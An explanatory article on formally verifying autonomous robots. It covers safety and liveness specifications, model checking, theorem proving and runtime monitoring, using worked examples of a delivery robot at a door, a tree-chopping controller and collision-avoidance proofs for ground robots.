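# Verifying autonomous robots from outside, compared with relying on their own reasoning

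## What is the difference between verifying a robot and letting it reason?

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions while it runs, without a person approving each one. Warehouse carriers, pilotless aircraft and driverless cars all do this to some degree, often near people whom a wrong action could hurt. Engineers have two ways to make such a machine act correctly. In external verification, someone analyses the robot from outside and shows that its behaviour meets a stated requirement. In internal reasoning, the robot itself derives what is true or what to do from facts it stores explicitly. An engineer can use both on the same machine.

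Suppose a delivery robot carrying parcels down a corridor has to pass through an automatic door into a mail room. The door opens now and then as people come and go, stays open for at least five seconds, and then closes. The robot needs three seconds to get through.

Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot a fixed rule: drive forward if the sensor reads "open" and nothing stands in the doorway, otherwise wait. A colleague builds a second robot that instead stores the facts that the mail room is behind this door, that the parcel belongs there, and that a robot can drive through an open, clear door to reach the other side. *Cognitive Robotics* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2007), a handbook chapter on robots of this second kind, describes the two computations that such a robot needs. "Legality" means determining whether the robot can perform a sequence of actions from a given starting state, and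 "projection" means determining whether some condition will hold afterwards. Here the door is open and clear, so driving through is legal, and projection shows that the robot will end up in the mail room with its parcel, so it concludes that it should enter.

If both robots arrive four seconds after the door has opened, both read "open" and go in, and a second later the door starts to close on them. The second robot's conclusion follows logically from its stored facts, but they omit that doors close.

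To verify the fixed rule, an outside analyst must prove that, no matter when the robot arrives, it will never be in the doorway while the door is moving. The proof fails, but the failure suggests a repair: the robot should enter only if the door opened no more than two seconds ago, because crossing takes three seconds and the door starts to close after five. For the reasoning robot, the analyst must prove the same thing but has more to check. The stored facts must be true and recent enough, and the robot's action theory (its logical description of the starting state, when each action is possible and what it changes) must include the closing of the door. The reasoning procedure must also draw only conclusions that follow, and finish before the door has shut.

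The repaired rule works even though the robot stores nothing about how long doors stay open. The engineer knew how long they do and put the number two into the rule. In a manifesto quoted by Levesque and Lakemeyer, Levesque and Reiter list this issue among the field's questions: what must the robot know about its environment, and what does only the designer need to know? They add that if a task turns out to need no reasoning while the robot runs, researchers should want to know what about the task makes reasoning unnecessary.

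Who does the reasoning is a separate question from whether anyone can look inside the robot, though people easily confuse the two. An analyst who reads the second robot's stored beliefs and works out what it would conclude from each of them is still verifying from outside, because the analyst is doing the reasoning. (Beliefs are worth verifying, and a later section covers them.) By contrast, a robot that follows a fixed rule may be sealed, so that the analyst can only observe its behavior.

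Whether an analyst can inspect a robot's software affects which verification methods they can use. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, separates symbolic software, which works with explicit statements and rules, from sub-symbolic software such as neural networks, and finds symbolic software relatively easy to inspect and sub-symbolic software much harder. Some checks need no inspection. In the experiments of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), monitors read only the state of a simulated world, which changes step by step as the agent acts. The experimenters could replace a scripted planner with a language model and change nothing else, because the monitors didn't depend on how the agent picked its actions.

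### Safety and liveness

Before anyone can verify the delivery robot, someone has to write a specification, which states precisely what the robot must always do, eventually do or never do. Two common kinds of requirement are safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot being in the doorway while the door is moving. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a robot with a parcel reaching the mail room.

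The distinction between safety and liveness comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Earlier methods were used to prove that a program stops and that it stops with the right answer. Lamport later recalled that few of the programs he cared about were supposed to stop, so he had to generalise these two properties. A robot's controller, which maps what the robot senses and any stored state to its next action, is usually not supposed to stop either.

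Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, wrote such requirements in temporal logic, which adds signs for "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In today's usual notation, □A means that A is true now and will always be true, and ◇A means that A is true now or will become true at some time. For the delivery robot, with → for "if … then", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

start → □ ¬(in doorway ∧ door moving)

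start → □ (has parcel → ◇ in mail room)

The word "start" means a proper initial state. This condition is needed because a robot switched on in the middle of a closing door has broken the safety property before it acts. "Eventually" means more than "possibly". Lamport gave it its own symbol and kept ◇ for "not never". The two are equivalent if time is a single line of actual events. If time branches, "eventually" must come true in every possible future, while "not never" needs only one. A robot that might get into the mail room with luck therefore does not satisfy the second formula.

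A specification needs both kinds of property. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. If the delivery robot took six seconds to cross, it could never enter early enough, so the repaired rule would keep it in the corridor forever and the first formula would still hold.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs; a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if every run σ outside it has some finite beginning, σᵢ, that no continuation β can repair:

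σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that brings the whole run into P:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two kinds are enough. Each calls for a different kind of proof. To prove safety, an analyst looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, the analyst typically finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left to the door.

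Someone watching a robot can detect a breach of safety from a finite record, but detecting a breach of liveness takes an infinite one (Tripakis, 2019, *Formal Specification*). After waiting outside the mail room for an hour, the robot has not yet violated ◇ ("eventually"), because it could still deliver the mail. Engineers can get around this by setting a deadline. "Delivers within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a record slightly longer than ten minutes can show that the robot broke it.

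### Four ways of checking from outside

**Model checking** is an automatic search through every reachable state of a program, or of a model, for a violation of the specification. Here the model is a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings. If time passes in whole seconds, the door has been closed or open for some number of seconds, and the robot is in the corridor, in its first, second or third second in the doorway, or in the mail room, there are a few dozen combinations. With the original rule, the search soon returns the bad run (the door opens, the robot enters at four seconds, the door closes) as a counterexample; with the repaired rule, it finds none. Luckcuck describes how a model checker was used on the Robot Operating System, software that passes messages between a robot's components, to verify that the receiving buffers never overflow, given their sizes and the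 rate at which each component sends. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found model checking in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed, against 24 for runtime monitoring and 18 for theorem proving. Model checking covers all runs of the model, but it does not establish whether the model resembles the building, and the number of states can become unmanageable. Ten such robots with five positions each have nearly ten million joint positions.

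**Theorem proving** derives the specification from a description of the system, in logical steps that a machine checks. Instead of using the numbers five and three, suppose the door stays open for at least H seconds, the robot needs at most C seconds to cross, and it enters only within W seconds of the opening. If W + C ≤ H, the robot is safe, because it enters by W and is out by W + C, and the door does not move before H. This argument covers every door and every robot speed, including the fractions of a second that the model checker's whole-second clock skipped. Such proofs can handle infinitely many states. They tend to require more skill than model checking, though the amount of work varies. Luckcuck cites a proof about the grasping algorithm of a robot arm, mounted on a satellite that collects orbital debris, in which the software checked three safety properties automatically. The door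 proof does not establish whether the real door and the real robot satisfy the inequality.

**Testing** runs the robot, or a simulation of it, and observes what happens. Tests on the physical machine include everything the model left out, such as a worn wheel or glare on a sensor. But they cover only the runs that somebody tried. Two hundred successful passages through a door don't show what the robot will do when a fire alarm makes the door close early, unless somebody set off the alarm during a test. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark of 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Even simple tests can be very good at finding bugs. In one study that Luckcuck cites, a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. But in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*,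 Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge testing and simulation insufficient on their own to ensure that autonomous robots are correct.

**Runtime monitoring** adds a component that watches the running robot and warns or intervenes when a stated condition no longer holds. The monitor may well run on the robot's own computer, but it is still an outside check because engineers set the condition beforehand and the monitor does not rely on the robot's conclusions. It covers the present run, including the fire alarm, and can catch events that no model contained. Luckcuck gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose designers used a model checker to show that it always keeps a safe distance in its modelled surroundings. On the road, a monitor compares the actual surroundings with the model, and if another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the car goes into a safe stop. A monitor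 does not establish what will happen in any other run, or whether there will still be time for a useful response. The intervention also needs its own analysis, because stopping would be among the worst responses for a delivery robot halfway through a closing door.

### What a proof depends on

Model checking and theorem proving can both produce a proof, but a proof about a robot is always relative to the specification, the model and the environment assumptions. An environment assumption is a claim about the world outside the robot that the proof depends on, such as that the door stays open for at least five seconds. The liveness proof also needs the assumption that the door opens infinitely often with the doorway clear, written □◇(door opens ∧ doorway clear). Without it, the robot might wait forever even if it works correctly.

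Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express a guarantee's dependence on its assumptions as an implication. Let m be the model, x the material used in the design (such as training data), w the real system, and e the conditions it meets. If m and x satisfy the guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this combination of model and world, then w also satisfies it under e. If an assumption fails, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the real robot.

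Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of computer-controlled physical systems. Of the labels they attached, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception, which suggests that many analyses assume accurate sensors without saying so. This is a particular concern for robots. Both versions of the delivery robot, for example, depend on the sensor being right when it reports "open". Such assumptions can be made explicit. One paper in the survey proves safety on the condition that, in any window of a given number of measurements, no more than a fixed number go missing. The survey also found that many safety guarantees hold only from a declared set of starting states, which is easy to overlook when someone reuses the result elsewhere.

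Assumptions can also go out of date. If the building manager shortens the door's open time to four seconds, the proof for the repaired rule no longer applies, even though nothing in the robot has changed. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, observe that traditional methods often keep development checks separate from operational ones, so the safety argument cannot adapt to such changes. They propose a framework to join the two and have built the design-time part, in which software regenerates the written argument whenever a formal specification or a verification result changes.

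The specification may be wrong. Engineers call checking for this validation, and Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction: the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?", and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?" The delivery robot's safety formula mentions the door but not the people walking through it. A robot that knocks over a clerk in the first two seconds after the door opens still satisfies the formula, and further proof about the door would not reveal the omission. The reasoning robot has the same problem, because someone has to give it its goal. If it is told only to get the parcel into the mail room, it may derive a valid plan that leaves the parcel in the middle of the floor.

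## Why must a robot that does no reasoning be verified?

A robot that does no reasoning still depends on facts about the world. The delivery robot's fixed rule, for example, depended on how long the door stays open. Since the robot doesn't store those facts, someone outside it has to check that its designer got them right and that the controller works whenever they are true.

Levesque and Reiter asked how to divide such facts between the robot and its designer. In the manifesto that Levesque and Lakemeyer quote, they also asked which information a robot needs at the outset and which it can acquire by perception. They were interested in why some tasks need no reasoning while the robot runs, because they wanted to do more than engineer controllers for one class of problems. McDermott (1992) took an engineer's approach in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*. He wrote that every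 robot has a controller but not every robot reasons about it, and that a robot needs no plan of its own if people can design the controller beforehand.

### Chopping down a tree of unknown thickness

The standard example in this literature is a robot that fells a tree. It has an axe and a sensor that reports whether the tree is up or down. Each chop removes one unit of thickness. The thickness is a whole number from 1 to 10, and nobody tells the robot which. No fixed number of chops will do, because three chops leave a tree of thickness 5 standing, and ten chops have the robot swinging at nothing once a thinner tree is down. Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, describes a controller that copes with all ten cases. With plainer names for its three control states, it is:

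- **Cut:** chop, then go to Check.
- **Check:** look at the tree. If it is up, go to Cut. If it is down, go to End.
- **End:** stop.

The robot remembers only which of these three states it is in. It doesn't store a count of its chops, an estimate of the tree's thickness, or the fact that chopping makes trees thinner.

The analyst does need such a statement, and can write it in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their effects. A situation in this language is a history of actions. S₀ is the real starting situation, before the robot has done anything, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A property that can change takes the situation as an argument, so d(s) is the thickness of the tree in s. Two axioms cover chopping:

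Poss(chop, s) ↔ d(s) ≥ 1

d(do(a, s)) = u ↔ (a = chop ∧ d(s) = u + 1) ∨ (a ≠ chop ∧ d(s) = u)

Under the first axiom, the robot can chop only if there is something left to chop. Under the second, the thickness after an action is u if it was u + 1 and the robot chopped, or if it was u and the robot did anything else. Without that last condition, the analyst would need a separate axiom for every action that doesn't change the thickness, such as looking at the tree.

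Looking is always possible. It returns "down" if d(s) = 0 and "up" otherwise. One more axiom fixes the starting situations that count as possible, using K(s, S₀) for "s is one of them":

K(s, S₀) → 1 ≤ d(s) ≤ 10

The analyst can now define correctness. The definition comes from Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, and in Belle's notation it reads:

∀s: K(s, S₀) → ∃s′: T\*(Cut, s, End, s′) ∧ d(s′) = 0

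Here T\*(Cut, s, End, s′) means that the controller, starting in Cut in situation s, reaches End in situation s′ through a sequence of its own steps. A step counts only if its action is possible then, and the next control state depends only on the current one and on what the sensor returns. The controller is correct if this formula follows logically from the action theory and the description of the controller. That is, from every starting situation that counts as possible, the controller reaches End with the tree down.

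The condition on steps rules out instructions that would succeed if followed but that nobody could follow. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a plan to reach a treasure by going through one of two doors. The plan can be carried out wherever the treasure is, but it is no use to someone who can't tell which door is the right one. A controller that moves only on its own sensor readings cannot contain such an instruction.

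For a tree of thickness 3, the run looks like this:

| Control state | Action | Thickness afterwards | Sensor | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | chop | 2 | – | Check |
| Check | look | 2 | up | Cut |
| Cut | chop | 1 | – | Check |
| Check | look | 1 | up | Cut |
| Cut | chop | 0 | – | Check |
| Check | look | 0 | down | End |

An analyst can cover the other nine tables with a single induction instead of writing each one out. The claim is that, for every n ≥ 1, a robot in Cut facing a tree of thickness n reaches End after exactly 2n actions, with the tree's thickness at 0.

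When the thickness is 1, the chop is possible because 1 ≥ 1. It leaves thickness 0, so the look returns "down" and the controller goes to End after two actions.

For the inductive step, suppose the claim holds for n and the tree has thickness n + 1. The chop is possible and leaves thickness n. Since n is at least 1, the look returns "up" and the controller goes back to Cut. The tree now has thickness n, so by assumption the controller finishes after 2n more actions, which makes 2(n + 1) in all.

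Both proof techniques from the previous section appear here. The invariant is that the tree is standing whenever the robot is in Cut, so it never attempts an impossible chop. The falling quantity is the tree's thickness.

The proof uses three facts that the designer needs to know but the robot does not: the tree is standing at the start, every chop removes a unit, and the sensor is right. The proof doesn't use the number 10, which the analyst needs only to work out that the longest run has twenty actions.

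### Why one bit is enough

This task needs no online reasoning because the right next action is the same for every thickness above zero. The robot only has to check whether the tree is still standing, which it can do by looking.

Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues (2011) proved a general result of this kind in *Qualitative Numeric Planning*. It covers problems with any number of non-negative quantities, where each action raises or lowers some of them by unpredictable amounts. The goal and the conditions for acting depend only on which quantities are zero. If any rule for choosing actions solves such a problem, then some rule based only on which quantities are zero also solves it, so a sensor that measured the tree's exact thickness would not help the robot.

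An algorithm called Sieve decides from outside whether a rule with loops always terminates. It draws a graph of the rule's possible steps and looks at each part where the robot could loop. Within each part, it deletes any step that lowers a quantity that no remaining step raises, since the robot cannot take such a step forever. If no loops remain, the rule terminates.

Suppose the goal is x = 0. Action b lowers y, and action a lowers x but raises y and is possible only when y = 0. The rule is to do b until y = 0, then do a, and repeat this until x = 0. At first Sieve cannot delete b, because a raises y. But nothing raises x, so Sieve deletes a. Then nothing raises y, so it deletes b too, which leaves no cycles. The test takes time polynomial in the number of zero/non-zero combinations, even though there are infinitely many actual states.

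The algorithm assumes that, in the physical world, repeated decreases eventually bring a quantity to zero. Chops that removed 1 unit, then a half, then a quarter and so on would never get through a tree of thickness 3, because together they remove less than 2. Srivastava and colleagues exclude this case by requiring each decrease either to be at least some fixed minimum or to remove whatever is left. This requirement is about axes and trees, and it isn't represented anywhere in a robot that follows the rule.

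### What happens if the tree is already down

Suppose a forester may have felled the tree before the robot arrives. The starting axiom becomes 0 ≤ d(s) ≤ 10, and nothing else changes. If the thickness is 0 at the start, the controller is in Cut, where its only action, chopping, is impossible. It therefore has no first step and cannot reach End, so the proof fails, with this starting situation as the counterexample.

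The robot has no information that could reveal the problem. It starts in Cut whether the thickness is 0, 1 or 10, and it doesn't use its sensor until after it has chopped. The theory doesn't define what happens when the robot attempts an impossible chop. The robot might swing at the air, or at a person clearing away branches. Deleting the rule about when chopping is possible would not save the proof. The other axioms would then give the tree a thickness of −1 after the first swing, the sensor would return "up" because −1 is not zero, and the robot would go on chopping forever.

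Starting the controller in Check fixes the fault. It then stops at once if the tree is down, and otherwise proceeds as before after one extra look. Levesque used his definition to examine variants of a small plan with redundant or missing sensing actions. Here, the first look is redundant if the tree is certain to be standing at the start, but otherwise leaving it out is a fault. Which case applies can't be determined from the controller alone, because it depends on the set of possible starting situations.

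Levesque described a plan as a program that the robot would know at the outset to lead to the goal. On that reading, K describes what the robot knows. The tree-chopping controller cannot store such knowledge, but the definition works just as well if K lists the starting situations that the designer must allow for, in which case someone has to make that list and justify it.

Giving the robot beliefs may not be enough to replace the designer's list, as *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2006) shows. The robot in the paper has three belief states about the tree: it is up, it is down, or its status is unknown. The robot chops when it believes the tree is up, looks when it doesn't know, and stops when it believes the tree is down. A common test for such plans requires every possible sequence of belief states to end at the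 goal. This plan fails because the robot could alternate between "up" and "unknown" forever. The three beliefs don't include the fact that a tree comes down if someone hits it often enough, so a robot chopping at a metal tree would go through the same beliefs.

They prove that any plan which passes this test has an upper limit on its number of actions, so the test rejects every plan whose loop may need to run for an unknown number of rounds. Their remedy is to describe the world as well as the beliefs, numbering the world states 0, 1, 2 and so on by how many chops the tree still needs. Every tree then has a finite number, and the plan works under a slightly different definition of success. If the tree were known to need at most ten chops, a robot that kept track of which thicknesses were still possible would pass even the original test, but in both cases someone has to supply the fact that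 chopping works.

### When a chop can fail

Real axes slip. In Belle's noisy version of the example, a chop removes one unit with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. The robot chooses to chop but has no control over which outcome it gets. The sensor is still exact. (A sensor that can be wrong calls for degrees of belief, a subject for the section on what a robot can establish by its own reasoning.)

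For a tree of thickness 3, three chops are enough only if all three succeed:

0.9³ = 0.729

Four chops are enough if at least three of them succeed:

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.6561 + 0.2916 ≈ 0.948

Five chops are enough with a probability of about 0.991. No number of chops raises that probability to 1, so the claim that the robot finishes after exactly 2n actions no longer holds. The controller needs no change because it never relied on a count, but the analyst needs a new definition of correctness because one starting situation can now lead to many different runs.

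Belle's first definition keeps Levesque's formula but replaces T\* with U\*, which admits every outcome that an action might have:

∀s: K(s, S₀) → ∃s′: U\*(Cut, s, End, s′) ∧ d(s′) = 0

The tree-chopping controller satisfies this formula because, for each thickness, there is a run in which every chop succeeds. It would still satisfy the formula if chops failed 999 times in a thousand. In the deterministic version, each starting situation allowed only one run, so satisfying the formula meant that the robot would succeed. When several runs are possible, it means only that the robot might succeed. Belle notes that planning researchers call this a weak plan.

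In a second controller from Belle's paper, the robot first tries to pick up a saw, without being able to sense whether it succeeded, and then tries to cut down a tree of thickness 1. If the tree falls, the robot stops; otherwise, the controller enters a part of its program that it can never finish. Because one run succeeds, the controller satisfies the weak definition, even though one failed attempt to pick up the saw leaves the robot permanently stuck.

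Belle's termination condition excludes this. Let q be any control state:

∀s: K(s, S₀) → ∀q, s′: (U\*(Cut, s, q, s′) → ∃s″: U\*(q, s′, End, s″))

From every state the controller can reach, there must still be a path to End. The saw controller fails this requirement because no such path exists after a fumbled pickup. The tree chopper meets it because, however many chops have failed, n good chops will finish the job if n units remain.

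Two gaps remain even when a controller satisfies both formulas. First, the termination condition doesn't mention the goal. For example, a robot facing a tree of thickness 1 might chop once and stop without checking whether the tree has fallen. This robot has at least one successful run and always terminates, but it leaves the tree standing one time in ten. The tree chopper avoids this fault because it enters End only after an exact sensor has returned "down".

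The other gap is that a robot that can always still finish may never do so. A run in which every chop fails satisfies the termination condition at each moment, since a good chop is always still possible. To rule out such a run, the analyst has to add an assumption. One option is fairness, which means that if the robot performs an action infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Another is that failures are independent, each with probability 0.1, so an endless run of them has probability zero. Both are assumptions about the environment, like the one the delivery robot needed about its door. If the axe goes blunt after the first slip, neither assumption holds, and the controller would still keep chopping.

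Sometimes an analyst cannot show that a controller succeeds from every starting situation and must decide how much success to require. Belle gives an example with three possible worlds: a wooden tree of thickness 1 with weight 0.4, a wooden tree of thickness 2 with weight 0.4, and a metal tree, which chopping doesn't affect, with weight 0.2. The controller fails the full definition because of the metal tree, but it meets a weaker one that requires a successful run from worlds with a total weight of at least 0.7. Belle does not think any one definition is right for every use. For a robot in a forest, 0.7 might be tolerable if someone retrieves it when it gets stuck chopping at a metal tree.

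### How much a robot can do without reasoning

Lin and Levesque (1998), in *What robots can do*, prove a result that applies well beyond simple tasks like tree chopping. They start from an action theory that describes the initial state and the robot's basic actions, including sensing actions that return yes or no, and ask which goals the robot can achieve. Their main theorem is that a simple robot programming language is universal, meaning that the robot can achieve any effectively achievable goal by running some program in that language. Roughly, a goal is effectively achievable if some computable way of choosing actions would bring it about. Lin and Levesque compare the theorem to the classic result that Turing machines and recursive functions, two very different definitions of computation, define the same set of computable functions.

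The theorem bears on Levesque and Reiter's question because it implies that, for a fixed goal and a fixed action theory, a robot running the right program can achieve anything that a robot deriving its actions from stored facts can. If a robot needs to reason while it runs, it must be for some reason other than achieving its goal in that setting.

The need for verification often arises because the robot must have the right program. The theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but not who will find it or how long that will take. Belle describes a procedure that would find one in principle by testing possible controllers one after another against the definition of correctness and returning the first that passes. He doesn't expect real planners to work that way. *Planning with Loops* (Levesque, 2005) uses one step to generate a looping plan and another to verify it offline. Both approaches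 make the check that this section carried out by hand part of the design process.

The goal may also change. McDermott's example is a mobile robot that receives another errand while it is running several. Its designer could have written a program for any particular list of errands, but hardly for every possible list, and McDermott wants the robot to work out for itself where the new errand fits.

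The theorem also takes the action theory as given. If the theory omits the felled tree, a program can meet every definition of correctness above and still fail in the forest.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

One school of robot designers rejected the description so far, in which the designer knows everything and the robot knows nothing. *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. In the usual account, the machine stores a sentence that expresses the fact, or can derive one from other stored sentences. In the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings.

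Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, define exactly when part of a machine carries information about the world. Let x be a part of the machine that can take different values, and let p be a proposition about the world. In world state s, x carries the information that p if p is true in every world state where x has the same value as it has in s.

Suppose a robot with a front bumper and one bit of memory drives along a corridor. The bit starts at 0, changes to 1 when something first presses the bumper, and then stays at 1. If the robot can hit only the wall at the far end, the bit is 1 only in world states in which the robot has reached that wall. By the definition, when the bit is 1, the robot knows that it has reached the end of the corridor, even though it contains no sentence about walls or corridors.

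If people walk in the corridor, the bit may be 1 because the robot bumped into one of them. The bit then carries only the information that the robot has touched either the wall or a person, even though the robot itself hasn't changed. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that the information a state carries depends on constraints on the rest of the system, including how the machine acts. In the empty corridor, a 1 means that the robot is at the wall now if it stops permanently on contact and nothing can push it away. If it backs away after contact, a 1 means only that it has touched the wall.

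The same definition explains why the tree-chopping proof broke. As long as the thickness starts between 1 and 10, being in Cut carries the information that the tree is standing, and the robot can chop only a standing tree. If the thickness can also start at 0, the robot may be in Cut beside a felled tree, so the state no longer carries that information. Starting in Check restores the information, because the robot then enters Cut only after the sensor returns "up".

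Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, observe that this kind of knowledge satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without any stored formulas. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true. This follows from the definition, because the actual world state is one of those in which x has its present value. An agent in S5 also knows what it knows, which holds here because x carries the same information in every world state where it has the same value.

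### From a specification to a circuit

Designers can also use the definition in reverse. They state what a part of the machine should know, and a compiler builds a circuit to match. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, reproduce Kaelbling's example for Ruler, the program that generates the perception side. The designer states what an input means (whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining), a fixed fact (whenever it is raining, the ground is wet), and how the world changes (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out). The designer also states what the output should mean (if the output bit is on, the ground is wet).

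One circuit that would do the job has a second input that is on whenever the sun is out. Write R for the rain bit, S for the sun bit and W for the output, and let t count the ticks of the machine's clock:

W(t) = R(t) ∨ (W(t − 1) ∧ ¬S(t))

This takes three logic gates and a one-tick memory, with W off at the start. Another induction proves that W has its intended meaning. If W and R are both on, it is raining, so the ground is wet. If W is on and R is off, then W was on a tick earlier and the sun is not out, so the ground was wet then and still is. The specification and proof use the words "rain" and "wet", but the circuit has only voltages. It doesn't manipulate symbols, and its response time has a provable limit.

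A companion language, Gapps, generates the action side. The designer writes a top-level goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. The compiler turns these into a list of conditions, each with an action, and then into a circuit that outputs the action for the first true condition. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a robot with three goals in order of priority: don't crash, get a block into a certain room, and don't bother people. The robot pushes the block as long as it can. If the block is in a corner, where pushing it would make the robot hit a wall, the circuit drops the lowest-priority goal and the robot asks a person to move the block. Once the block is clear of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler did all the manipulation of goals before the robot was switched on, though an onlooker might well believe that the robot had thought the matter over.

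Kaelbling and Rosenschein proved their compilation procedure correct, but the proof is too limited to make further verification of such a circuit unnecessary. They proved that whenever one of the conditions is true, the attached action "leads to" the goal. For a goal that the robot has yet to achieve, this means only that the action is consistent with the goal eventually coming true. If the goal is for a block to arrive somewhere, standing still usually qualifies, because the block could still arrive later. Kaelbling and Rosenschein concede that the definition may seem too weak, and explain that real progress is hard to define without reference to a particular task. The conditions may also fail to cover every situation, in which case the circuit outputs an error. Finally, the compiler does not check whether the designer's rules and facts are correct. If the designer forgets that the ground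 under a tree can dry in the wind, the compiler will produce a circuit whose output bit is sometimes on when the ground is dry.

### Is this only the designer's knowledge?

A natural objection is that the contact bit knows nothing, and that the knowledge exists only in the designer's description of the bit. Rosenschein's account gives this some support, because he treats logic as a language that someone else uses to analyse the machine.

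The complaint is wrong if it means that the designer can describe the bit in any way he likes. The bumper, the robot and the corridor determine whether the bit is 1 only after the robot has reached the wall. If the bumper sometimes closes when the robot rolls over a cable, a 1 doesn't show that the robot has reached the wall, whatever is written in the documentation. The designer does choose which world states to consider, but he can also get that wrong, as he did when the list omitted the felled tree.

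The complaint is right, though, if the definition is meant to describe what the robot can work out. A theorem of arithmetic is true in every world state, so by the definition the contact bit carries all of arithmetic. It also carries every logical consequence of the robot's having reached the wall, including those nobody has derived. The robot can't act on any of this unless a designer has noticed the consequence and wired it to a motor.

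For verification, it matters little how the dispute over the word "knowledge" is settled. The tree-chopping robot could store the sentence "the tree is standing" and chop whenever it holds that sentence. If the sentence was installed at the factory and the forester has already felled the tree, the robot swings at nothing, just as the controller without sentences did. An analyst has to show that the robot holds the sentence only when the tree is standing, which is the same proof that the control state Cut required. Stored sentences do let the robot combine facts in ways its designer did not foresee, as McDermott's robot must when the extra errand arrives. A compiled circuit can't do this because its designer has already drawn every conclusion it will use. The circuit doesn't contain the facts behind those conclusions, so whoever moves the robot to a new corridor needs a written list of them.

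## How can a moving robot be proved not to hit anything?

The tree-chopping robot acted in whole steps, with nothing changing in between, but a moving robot keeps travelling between decisions and can't stop instantly. The proof about the delivery robot and its door avoided this difficulty by taking the crossing time as given. To prove that the robot won't hit a clerk in the corridor, an analyst has to reason about its speed, its braking distance and the delay before its next decision.

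A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) treats wheeled robots as hybrid systems and proves several theorems about collisions. The robots' controller follows the dynamic window algorithm, in which the robot considers the arcs it could drive next, discards those on which it could not stop in time, and picks the remaining arc that best serves its goal. The proofs leave out this last step and show that every remaining arc is safe, so the theorems hold however the robot picks.

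### A robot as a program

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, in which an analyst describes the robot, its surroundings and their physics as a single program. Its building blocks are:

- x := 3 sets x to 3, and x := \* sets x to any real number at all.
- ?F continues only if F is true.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either one, and α\* repeats α any number of times.
- x′ = v & Q lets x change at the rate v for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.

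Several of these leave a choice open, so one proof can cover many behaviours. An analyst who doesn't know what a pedestrian will do specifies only that the pedestrian's velocity is within some limit, and then has to prove the theorem for every velocity within that limit.

In outline, the robot's program is:

(obstacle; (brake ∪ stay ∪ drive); move)\*

In "obstacle", the obstacle takes any direction and any speed up to V. The robot then has three options. It may brake at any time, which sets its acceleration to −b. It may stay where it is if its speed is zero. It may accelerate at the rate A along any curve, but only if the gap to the obstacle is larger than a safe distance D. In "move", both travel for at most ε seconds, the longest time that can pass before the robot decides again. Without this limit, the controller might never run again, and no proof would be possible. The model treats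 the robot as a point and enlarges the obstacles to compensate.

The logic has two ways to make a claim about a program. [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one. With v for the robot's speed, one of the safety theorems is:

start → [(obstacle; (brake ∪ stay ∪ drive); move)\*] (v ≠ 0 → gap > 0)

A run may end after any number of rounds and at any point during a movement, so "after every run" covers every moment of the robot's journey.

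### Who is to blame for a collision?

That theorem allows collisions when the robot is standing still. No controller could prevent all of those, since someone can always walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore count a robot as safe if it is never to blame for a collision, and they define blame in several ways.

**Static safety** applies where nothing but the robot moves. The robot must never touch an obstacle, and it is to blame for any collision.

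**Passive safety** applies where obstacles move too. It requires that the robot never touch an obstacle while driving. If a collision happens when the robot has stopped, the obstacle is to blame. The proof's only assumption about obstacles is that none moves faster than V.

A passively safe robot could still pull out in front of a cyclist and stop, leaving the cyclist no way to avoid it, and the cyclist would be at fault under the definition. **Passive friendly safety** rules this out by also requiring the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to react and brake. If the obstacle has that room and doesn't use it, the obstacle is at fault. The proof must therefore assume a longest reaction time τ and a weakest braking rate bₒ for the obstacle. It also has an added ⟨α⟩ part showing that the obstacle has at least one way to stop before contact. In this part, the obstacle travels in a straight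 line, so that the robot cannot rely on other cars changing lanes.

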